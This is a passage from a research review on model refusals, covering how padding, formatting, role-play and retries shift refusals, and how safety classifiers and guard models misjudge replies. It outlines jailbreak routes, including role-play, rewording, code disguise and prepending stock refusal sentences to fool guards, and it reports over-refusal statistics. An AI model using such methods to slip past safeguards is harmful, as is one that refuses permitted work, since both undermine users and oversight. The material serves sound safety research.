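| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 57.9% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 0% | 12.5% | 36.2% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 15.4% | – | – |

The rise is very large in the two Claude models, modest in Qwen 35B, and not always steady. The models rarely accepted the false number instead, doing so in at most 8.3% of replies for any combination of model, length and format.

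Most of the questions changed from one length to the next, so an unusually hard batch could have created a false trend. To check this, Eliav repeated 20 anchor questions from the shortest text at every longer length. Refusals still rose with length. But each longer text began with the shorter ones, so the facts behind the anchor questions were always near the start, and the check doesn't cover facts deeper in the text.

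Format also mattered, but its effect varied by model. The same facts appeared as markdown lists, plain lines, prose or tables. At their longest lengths, Sonnet 5 and Gemini declined more often with markdown and prose, while Haiku and Qwen 27B declined more often with plain lines and tables. Tables took 37% more tokens than plain lines, but length can't explain Sonnet 5's pattern, because it declined less often with tables, the longest format, than with markdown or prose.

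Lost competence explains only part of this. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku still answered 82 to 87% of direct questions correctly in three of the formats, and 38% in plain lines. It could find most of the facts in those three formats, yet it declined nine in ten questions with a false premise. At 512,000 tokens of markdown, Sonnet 5 declined only about a quarter of the direct questions. Comparing a stated number with the text may be harder than looking one up.

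Eliav suggests another possible cause. Developers train models not to give confident wrong answers, which may teach them to decline whenever they are unsure. Asking a model the same questions before and after that training would test this, but Eliav has not done so.

A false premise does not normally have this effect in short prompts. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) gave four models school mathematics problems that had no valid answer. The models reliably declined when essential information was missing, but usually calculated an answer when the premise was impossible.

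The same reluctance could explain some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals, since padding also lowered its task scores. If so, its refusals of harmless tasks should have risen about as much as its refusals of harmful ones. Reluctance alone would not explain why refusals of fraud and other illegal tasks rose at shorter lengths than refusals of other tasks did.

### Blocks by a separate classifier

Anthropic's safety classifiers run on every user request to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

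Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how such screening works. The company trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. An earlier version checked inputs and outputs separately. The newer version judges them together, because an answer can look harmless without the question that led to it. A simple probe first checks the model's internal activations in every exchange, and only suspicious exchanges go on to a more powerful classifier, which saves computing power.

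Fable 5's safeguards also have two stages, according to SC Media, and the first screens the model's activations. The classifiers therefore depend partly on the model. Formatting that disturbs the model's activations could change what the first stage detects, much as light typos weakened David and colleagues' activation monitor.

A block looks different from a refusal that the model writes, which arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a blocked request returns a technically successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason and, usually, a category such as "cyber".

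Researchers who save only the text can easily confuse the two. A block may leave an empty reply, or one that breaks off partway. Continuing the conversation after a block leads to more refusals unless the user removes or rewrites the blocked turn, so one false alarm can count several times in a long test. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so a careless test could record Opus's answer as Fable's.

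Published false-alarm rates are low. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) instead describes the 0.38% as the refusal rate on all production traffic, which would include any harmful requests. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Such averages are a poor guide to what happens near sensitive topics, because most traffic is probably far from them. For example, the classifier on Claude Opus 5 blocked a far larger share of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5 triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, but that figure includes justified blocks as well as false alarms.

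Anthropic deliberately accepts some false alarms. Its "safety margin" blocks requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones are missed. The margin on Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers is wide, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology queries sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anyone who compared Fable 5's refusals in July and September could have mistaken the effect of the retrained classifier for a change in the model.

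Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the cybersecurity classifiers still block some harmless uses and trigger more often than those on Opus 5. It also reports that the model rarely over-refused, but Anthropic tested this without the extra classifiers. Users can therefore see many harmless requests blocked even if the model itself rarely over-refuses. The wide margin may also help explain the spaced-digit refusals, since a classifier might not classify a long row of separated digits as clearly safe.

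### Refusal wording and guard models

Researchers can test openly available classifiers, often called guard models, more directly. Feng, Zang and colleagues (*When Refusal Looks Safe*, 2026) added one sentence to the start of replies labelled harmful. Some of the added sentences were stock refusals, though the harmful content still followed. The controls were a fact about Paris, a neutral introduction and a remark that the topic involved safety. The table gives the share of 282 harmful replies for which at least one of three sentences changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

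| Guard model | Control sentences | Refusal sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 0.7% | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 5.0% | 21.7% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 3.6% | 4.9% |

WildGuard had flagged only 67.4% of the unmodified replies, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The control sentences reversed very few. A small amount of irrelevant text therefore has little effect on guard models, whereas Chen and colleagues found that thousands of words of it greatly reduced detection.

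The training data may explain why refusal wording has such an effect. WildGuard's training set has 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. In GuardReasoner's set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of a harmless reply, even when harmful content follows it. The two Nemotron guards were trained on more varied safe replies, including warnings and offers of other help, and refusal sentences affected them little more than the control sentences did.

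The guards differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't prove the cause. But WildGuard also made more errors as the added wording expressed a refusal more completely. In seven guards, Feng and colleagues then suppressed a small set of internal components linked to the shortcut. The average error rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before.

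This resembles the refusal triggers that chat models learn, since both come from wording that predicts a label in training. But refusal wording has the opposite effect on a guard, making it more lenient. Feng and colleagues looked only for harmful replies that guards stopped flagging, so their results don't show whether irrelevant text or formatting makes a guard flag something harmless, as seems to have happened with the spaced digits.

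### Errors in scoring

Researchers also use guard models to score experiments, so the same shortcut can distort refusal rates. If a reply opens with an apology and then gives harmful instructions, a guard that relies on the apology may record it as safe.

Scoring errors matter most when they are more common under one condition than another. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests with or without padding, but words 20 of the refusals unusually when padding is added. A search for stock refusal phrases would miss those 20, so the measured refusal rate would fall from 80% to 60% although the model had made the same decisions.

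Searching replies for refusal phrases can overcount or undercount refusals, as the Door-in-the-Face experiments showed. Formatting or padding could change the size of the error by altering how a model words its replies.

Model judges usually do better than phrase searches, but their quality varies. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025), ChatGPT-5's labels correlated with human labels at about 0.98, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a phrase search, while GPT-oss's correlation was negative. Smaller judges often missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with some help.

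The choice of judge may have little effect on the overall compliance rate even when judges label many individual replies differently. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three alternative judges each disagreed with the main judge on 9 to 15% of replies to harmful queries, but the measured compliance rate of the system under test stayed between 1.96% and 2.82% across all four judges.

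In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, to label about 35,000 replies to harmful prompts as refusals, partial answers or compliance. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the replies, but Llama labelled as refusals 940 of the 2,915 replies that Haiku labelled as compliance. The compliance rate was 8.3% with Haiku's labels and 5.6% with Llama's, so switching judges between two experiments could look like a change in safety.

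The form of a reply can also affect how a judge labels it. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were inconsistent across paraphrased or translated versions of the same response. A change in the prompt could therefore change the label by changing the style of the answer, even if it didn't change whether the model refused.

Sometimes the judge itself refuses. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, tested possible judges and found that up to 70% of judgements on unsafe prompts in those languages failed or were blocked. If researchers drop these judgements, the remaining replies may not represent the whole set.

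Many benchmarks in effect count a reply as safe merely because it is too incoherent to do harm, but *AfriGuard* does not. In Larsen's tests, harmful compliance was lowest at the setting with the most randomness, but Larsen warns that this may reflect less coherent replies rather than better safety.

### The same request, asked again

Even with a perfect judge, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model always takes the most likely token.

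Larsen measured this variation with 876 harmful prompts and four open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the answers, and the table shows how many prompts had answers with more than one of the three labels.

| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
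| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Many of these changes were between a refusal and a partial answer. Over all 20 runs, the models' responses changed label on an average of 24.9% of prompts, but on only 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals. Llama's unstable prompts were concentrated in areas where the rules are unclear. Of 112 requests that seemed to involve copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

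The changes at temperature 0 are more surprising, since the model should give the same reply every time. Larsen suggests that tiny rounding differences in the hardware are a likely cause. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 154 of the prompts (17.6%). The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to the identical replies for nine of those 154 prompts.

Random variation of this kind mostly averages out over a large set of requests, so it can't explain changes as large as GPT-4.1-nano's rise in refusals or the spaced-digit refusals.

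Random variation between runs matters more for small effects. In David and colleagues' experiment, light typos seem to have changed about 3.4% of refusal decisions. Larsen's Llama results at temperature 0 imply that two runs of the same prompt could differ in up to about 2.6% of cases, so light typos may have changed little more than rerunning the prompts would. Heavy typos changed 20% of Llama's decisions, which is well beyond chance. They changed 8% of Qwen 3's, which is less convincing because its repeated runs vary more. The comparison is rough because Larsen used different prompts and counted partial answers separately.

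Studies that report the worst result from several versions of a prompt have a related problem. With enough versions, one may succeed by chance even if none has any effect. Running the original prompt as many times as all the altered versions combined would show how much of the result is due to chance.

Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama, a single run matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The tests used only harmful prompts, so they don't measure how much over-refusal varies. They also covered only models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models may be more consistent.

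### Clear answers to harmful requests

These explanations account for extra refusals better than they account for coherent compliance with harmful requests. A model that loses competence at a task should give worse help. A classifier can only block answers, so if it misses a harmful request, the model still has to comply before any harm results.

Scoring errors and chance are also too small to explain the largest increases. One stray space made Vicuna-7B comply with every harmful request in the test, and the researchers mostly agreed with the scoring when they read the responses themselves. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote coherently when misread padding tokens weakened its refusals, and Gemini 3 Flash had to find the harmful request inside a long book text before fulfilling it.

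In these cases the models were still competent enough to answer. They may have stopped detecting the harm, which would itself be a loss of competence, or they may have detected it and complied anyway.

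## Do models still recognise harm when their refusals change?

Researchers can't answer this question from a model's replies, because a model can write the same answer whether or not it detects the harm in a request, but its activations may differ. If the harm signal in the activations stays strong while refusals fall, the model still detects harm but acts on it differently, as the threshold view predicts. The wording view could still be right, since a model might detect harm yet refuse because of learned wording. Researchers therefore have to test both whether the harm signal remains and whether refusals depend on it.

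### How researchers find a direction

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. We can treat such a list as a point in space, and a direction as a line of movement through that space. The refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. At a given layer and token position, they subtracted one average from the other:

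r = mean(x over harmful instructions) − mean(x over harmless instructions)

Here x is the list of activations for one instruction, and r points from the typical activations for harmless instructions to those for harmful ones. The team calculated r at every layer and at each token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, then kept the version that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

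A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues also changed the activations directly. When they added r, models refused harmless instructions. When they removed the part of the activations along r, models largely stopped refusing harmful ones. Both interventions worked in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

These tests show that refusals depend on r and that adding r is enough to cause one, but they don't show what r represents. With r added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. The model may have come to represent yoga as harmful, or adding r may have forced a refusal that the model then explained with a stock reason.

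Later work supports the main result but makes the direction look less universal. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated the removal test on twelve models with a billion parameters each. Removing the direction raised the share of plainly harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 22–30% to 80–98%. In three of the models, the team also tried removing a random direction, which changed that share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

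The twelve models came from three pretraining runs on the same data, followed by the same safety training. Yet refusal directions from different runs were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero (identical directions have a similarity of 1). One run's direction had almost no effect in another run's model until the team rotated it to fit that model. Chang and colleagues also cite research that describes refusal within a single model as a cone of several directions rather than one.

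### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the refusal direction also represents harm. Many researchers had assumed that it did, because Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones. The paper examined harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused, which should show whether the activations vary with the harmfulness of the request or with the model's refusal.

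At the last token of the instruction, the model's internal representations of harmful requests were similar whether it refused or answered them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, the harmful requests it answered resembled the harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused grouped with other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but with refused requests at the end of the prompt. On this evidence, a model can refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

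The harm direction is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the instruction's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish their effects. They asked models whether a request, such as one to make a cake, could cause harm, and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

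They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The test doesn't fully establish this, because "No" is also a natural way to refuse. When the request was harmful, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally would mean the model now considered the request safe. The direction probably just makes refusing words more likely whatever the question, in which case the answers reveal little about the model's judgement. Still, the two directions had opposite effects on the same question, which is good evidence that they are different.

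Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal signs of harm. They built a detector from those signs and tested it on requests that used persuasion to get past refusals. In their summary of the work, they report that it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3.

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the question test with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that matched the size of the change and included a random direction for comparison. The causal evidence that this direction controls judgements of harm is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

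The harm signal is probably not a single direction either. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) calculated a direction for each of 11 kinds of harm in three models. They used closely matched requests, such as plans for a hidden indoor operation to grow either cannabis or heirloom tomatoes. They then subtracted what each direction shared with a general harm direction. For some kinds of harm, adding the remainder still made models describe harmless requests as potentially harmful.

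Across the 11 categories, the directions that most increased judgements of harm also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.94. But a larger increase in judged harm didn't always bring more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence raised judgements of harm by 60.6 points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. The direction for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by just 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%.

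### Whether refusals use the harm signal

The activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, differ very clearly between harmful and harmless requests. Reblitz-Richardson reports a d′ of 5.01 between the two groups along the harm direction. If both groups were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 0.6% of requests. This d′ measures how well someone with access to the activations could separate the requests, not whether the model refuses them.

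The harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS are related. Their cosine was only 0.16 when the refusal direction came from later in the input, but this understates the relation because it compares directions from different tokens. When both directions came from the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, mostly because they were computed from overlapping sets of requests. Within the model's written reasoning, where the sets overlapped less, it was 0.49.

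To test for dependence, Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests with opposite moral verdicts. The experiment copied activations from one request to the other and measured how far the second moved along the refusal direction. It then copied only part of the activations, either the harm direction alone or a broader set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral content. The table shows how much of the effect of the full copy each part reproduced.

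| Model | Harm direction alone | Broader moral directions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% |

The broader set can have less effect than the harm direction, as it does in OLMo-3, because much of the harm direction lies outside the set. The same set reproduced 66% of the effect on OLMo-3's moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this model's refusals depend on information about harm but not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong.

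Harm clearly has some influence, but the harm direction explains only a third of the effect in OLMo-3, so learned wording could explain much of the rest. The experiment also measured movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals, which are rare in this model. With only 42 pairs, the difference between refusal and moral judgement is uncertain, and a 95% interval for one version of it includes zero.

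Llama is an exception because its refusals draw on moral content well beyond harm, although harm alone still reproduces more of the effect than it does in OLMo-3. Refusal and moral judgement are also harder to separate in Llama. Removing its refusal direction cut its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to about 60%, while OLMo-3's accuracy barely changed. Qwen's refusals use more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. GPT-OSS had no exchange test, so its cosines show only a correlation between harm and refusal.

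Versions of OLMo-3 saved throughout its training show when these directions appeared. The moral directions had formed by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees but otherwise left them unchanged. The pretrained model had only a weak version of the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the later one. Since refusal developed later, it makes sense that further training can weaken it without erasing what the model represents about harm.

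### Where role-play breaks the link

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) looked for the point where a request's harmfulness stops affecting the reply. They placed harmful requests in four role-play settings and wrote a harmless version of each with the same topic and form. Refusal rates for harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 0–10.4%.

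The team measured the average gap between the harmful and harmless versions at the request itself and at the template tokens that open the reply. They scored this gap against the gap for the same requests without role-play. A score of 1 means the gap was just as strong, and 0 means no trace of it remained in the original direction. These are the scores in the later layers of three models, for requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions.

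| Requests refused without role-play | At the request | At the start of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| No longer refused with role-play | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Still refused with role-play | – | 0.26–0.30 |

The signal was therefore strong where the model read the request and weak where it began to answer. However, much of the gap at the request could remain even if the model had stopped treating the request as harmful, because the harmful and harmless versions use different words and role-play leaves those words unchanged. At the start of the reply, the gap shrank considerably even for requests that the models still refused, so it is more informative to compare these with the requests they no longer refused. The signal at that point was two to three times stronger for the requests they still refused.

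For the Llama and Qwen models, the role-play versions also lacked the short system message that came with the plain requests. The missing message probably isn't the main cause, because Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

Next, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference in activations back at the start of the reply. In the best settings, models again refused every harmful request, although the team had calculated the correction from those same requests. This shows that activations at that point can control refusal, but not that compliance normally results from the weakened harm signal.

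In later tests on new requests, a related correction that reversed the internal effect of the fictional setting also raised refusals of harmless requests, by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Much of the recovery in refusals came from the models refusing more readily overall rather than better separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found a similar problem in a small Qwen model under another kind of attack. Adding the harm direction mainly made the model refuse more requests of every kind. Refusals of harmful requests returned to 71–83% at best, but the model then also refused 40–50% of harmless ones. A monitor that only read the same harm signal caught every harmful request under attack with no false alarms, so the model still contained the information needed to separate the two.

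Some attacks do weaken the harm signal at the request. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measured this signal at the end of the instruction and found that successful jailbreaks lowered it significantly in most of the models tested. The effect seems to depend on the type of attack. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals just before Llama-3.1-8B replied to three types of attack. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Disguising the request as code lowered both.

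Rewording can change what a request appears to be for, so a weaker harm signal may partly reflect a real change in the text. More surprisingly, the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. An active refusal direction therefore does not guarantee a refusal, even if removing the direction usually prevents one.

Chua and colleagues found signs of harm again after the reply began under all three attacks, although they were weaker when the request was disguised as code. They interpret this as the model recognising harmful content while writing it. But the direction they used came from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it might respond to the text's topic or style as well as its harm. They also found that the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned in Llama's middle layers and nearly perpendicular in its late ones. Two studies that examine different layers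 could therefore disagree about how separate harm and refusal are, and both be right.

### Harm or style of speech

All these measurements assume that the directions represent what their names suggest. A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 casts doubt on this. Each of its 20 sets of four short texts combined a harmful and a harmless topic with two styles of speech. One set, for example, had instructions for making ransomware, instructions for making a screensaver, and a plain statement about each. Across nine models, style affected scores on a supposed refusal direction far more than harm did, with an average partial η² of 0.64 compared with 0.08. In 77% of the sets, the harmless text scored higher than the harmful one.

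This is weaker evidence against the refusal direction than it appears. The author calculated the direction from pairs of short replies, such as "I can't" and "Of course", rather than from harmful and harmless requests. The experiment also averaged activations over whole texts, which dilutes the effect of changing one word, and did not check whether adding or removing the direction changed refusals. Changing an instruction into a statement also removed the request, and it is reasonable for a model to react differently to an instruction to write malware than to a sentence that mentions malware.

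The author then built a direction from the differences between harmful and harmless instructions, and that direction still mostly reflected style. This is a better test, but its method looks for the largest variation among the pairs, which may not be what the pairs have in common. Taking the difference between the two groups' averages, as Arditi and colleagues did, would have been a fairer test of a shared harm signal.

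The worry is reasonable, because many studies compare requests that differ in more than harm. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) calculated its refusal direction from 450 harmful AdvBench prompts and 450 harmless Alpaca prompts. Chua and colleagues compared AdvBench with UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. In both comparisons, the harmful prompts may also differ from the harmless ones in length, topic and phrasing, and the resulting direction could reflect any of these differences.

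Matched requests reduce this problem, and the studies by Park, Reblitz-Richardson and Chowdhury all used them to measure harm. None of these studies suggests that style explains the whole harm signal. But removing the harm from a request means changing at least one word, and the signal may partly reflect that word. Chowdhury and colleagues also found that one of their "harmless" requests was still harmful and another was garbled, but leaving out both pairs barely changed the results they rechecked.

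### What this implies for padding and formatting

No published experiment seems to have tracked both the harm direction and the refusal direction while changing padding or formatting. The results above come mostly from jailbreaks that alter far more than a few spaces or some filler, so applying them to padding and formatting is an inference.

These models process text from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Text added after a request therefore can't change the activations at the request itself. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 may stop refusing a request when the marker that closes the user's turn is missing. Since that marker comes after the request, the harm signal at the end of the request must be the same with or without it.

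The same reasoning applies to the random tokens that Hadeliya and colleagues placed after their tasks, assuming that GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast work in this way, as nearly all chat models do. Whatever changed the models' refusals happened between the end of the task and the reply. The harm signal may have faded, as it seems to under role-play, which could help explain why Grok refused less often but not why GPT-4.1-nano refused more often. The signal may also have stayed the same while the threshold for refusing changed, or the model may have lost track of the task itself.

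Padding or typos before the end of a request can change its activations, but two results suggest that information about harm remains after small changes. When models mistakenly processed padding tokens placed in front of a prompt, their activations drifted along the refusal direction, but harmful and harmless prompts stayed mostly separate. David and colleagues' monitor still detected malicious requests with light typos once it averaged over several tokens. This evidence is indirect because neither experiment compared the harm signal with refusals of the same requests.

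Formatting also makes perceived harm harder to measure, because researchers usually read the harm signal at the last token of the instruction. In David and colleagues' tests, replacing a final question mark with a slash considerably shifted the activations at that token. A change in final punctuation could therefore look like a change in perceived harm. Averaging over several tokens might help, as it did for the typo monitor.

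Movement along the refusal direction is also weak evidence of a specific effect on refusal unless activations move less along other directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that inserting text into GPT-OSS's reasoning moved its activations along the refusal direction, but they moved as far along about one in five random directions. Padding could likewise shift activations generally without specifically affecting refusal.

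Chance differences in pretraining might be enough to make GPT-4.1-nano and Grok react to the same padding in opposite ways. Chang and colleagues measured how often each of 150 small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. When two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples, their results for individual prompts correlated at 0.98. When they came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81, only slightly higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different data. But this experiment did not test padding, and its models were much smaller than GPT-4.1-nano and Grok.

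A direct test would measure the harm signal at the end of the request and again at the start of the reply, for matched harmful and harmless requests with and without padding. If padding made refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rise or fall together, while the gap between their harm signals stayed the same at both points, that would be good evidence for a changed threshold. If the gap shrank by the start of the reply, the model would be losing information about harm before it decides whether to refuse. Outside researchers can't see the activations of GPT-4.1-nano or Grok, but they could run this test on DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model whose refusals also changed with padding.

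## Do over-refusal and jailbreaks have a common cause?

If padding or odd formatting makes a model lose information about harm before it decides whether to refuse, that loss could cause both over-refusals and jailbreaks, and one fix might reduce both. If padding or formatting only shifts the threshold for refusing, a fix that reduces one error will increase the other.

### Moving the threshold or adding noise

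Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, as in the earlier worked example. Noise in the evidence has a different effect. A change in formatting would add noise if it made some requests look slightly more harmful to the model and others slightly less, regardless of how harmful they are. Nobody seems to have fitted this idea to data on formatting or padding, but its predictions follow from signal detection theory.

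Let the model's evidence of harm average 0 for harmless requests and d′ for harmful ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. The formatting adds noise with an average of zero and a variance of σ², independent of the evidence. Variances of independent quantities add up, so each group's variance becomes 1 + σ² and its spread becomes √(1 + σ²). The averages stay where they were, so d′ shrinks:

new d′ = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

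The earlier model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 2.56, and its threshold is midway between the two averages, 1.28 from each. With σ = 1, the noise is as large as the natural variation within each group, so the spread grows from 1 to 1.41 and d′ falls to 1.81. The threshold is then 0.91 spreads from each average, and about 18% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so both error rates rise from 10% to about 18%. They would rise to about 13% with σ = 0.5 and to about 28% with σ = 2.

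Noise would increase a cautious model's harmful compliance by a larger factor. If the model refused 97% of harmful requests and 25% of harmless ones, noise with σ = 1 would triple its harmful compliance, from 3% to 9%, and raise its over-refusal from 25% to 32%.

Over-refusals and jailbreaks can both increase only if the noise varies from request to request. Padding that made every request look less harmful by the same amount would have the same effect as raising the threshold for refusal, which would increase jailbreaks but reduce over-refusals.

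Noise can also differ between attempts at the same request, and then a user can simply try again. If a model complies with a harmful request 2% of the time and each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A benchmark that sends each request once would report 2%. Retrying also helps honest users. With an over-refusal rate of 18%, two independent tries would both be refused only about 3% of the time. Easy retries therefore act somewhat like a higher threshold for refusing, since nearly everyone eventually gets an answer, including people making harmful requests.

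Treating repeated tries as independent is a strong assumption, however. If a model always complied with 2% of harmful requests and never with the rest, 50 tries at the same request would gain nothing over one. Real models fall between these two cases. In Larsen's repeated runs, about three quarters of the harmful prompts received the same label every time.

### Comparing models

OR-Bench provides the best-known evidence for a trade-off. Across its 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, as we would expect if the models differed mainly in their refusal thresholds.

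Some successive versions of the same model show this too. Cui and colleagues found that refusals of the hard harmless prompts fell from 57.4% in a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to 12.7% in a 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Gemini showed the opposite change, with 1.5 Pro much safer than 1.0 Pro but refusing 88.0% of the hard harmless prompts, up from 9.7%.

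The team also gave four models a system prompt that told them to be both helpful and safe. The later GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on toxic prompts and about 55 on harmless ones. Adding these increases to its starting rates leaves d′ at about 1.4 and lowers c from about 0.4 to −1.2. This calculation is rough because the increases are rounded, but the prompt seems to have changed almost nothing except the threshold. The same prompt worked better on Mistral Large, raising its refusal rate by about 20 points on toxic prompts and only about 10 on harmless ones.

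The correlation probably overstates the trade-off in ordinary use because of how Cui and colleagues selected the hard prompts, which they acknowledge inflates the Claude models' rates. Even among these older models, the trade-off had exceptions. The GPT-4 models refused 6.7 to 13.0% of the hard prompts, about as few as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo, but were much better at refusing toxic ones.

A newer comparison, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), seems to contradict OR-Bench. It found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 open models (−0.032), and concludes that the two errors are effectively independent.

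The data support a weaker conclusion. One model, Airavata-7B, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the toxic ones. Without it, the correlation between these two rates in the paper's results is about −0.38, so a modest trade-off remains. A rank correlation, which limits the influence of one extreme model, is about −0.3 even with Airavata included.

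Unreliable measurement may also hide part of the trade-off, because random errors tend to pull a correlation towards zero. Measurements from two judge models correlated at 0.990 for over-refusal rates but only 0.356 for harmful compliance rates. For Llama-3.1-8B on one benchmark, the measured harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other.

The two errors could have a common cause even if the correlation between their rates is near zero. Differences in threshold make the two error rates move in opposite directions across models, while differences in discriminability make them move together, so a sample with both could show no correlation. The 21 models include both, as these OR-Bench results show.

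| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Llama and DeepSeek seem to differ mostly in their threshold for refusing. Qwen refuses harmless requests and answers harmful ones less often than Airavata does, so it must be better at telling the two apart.

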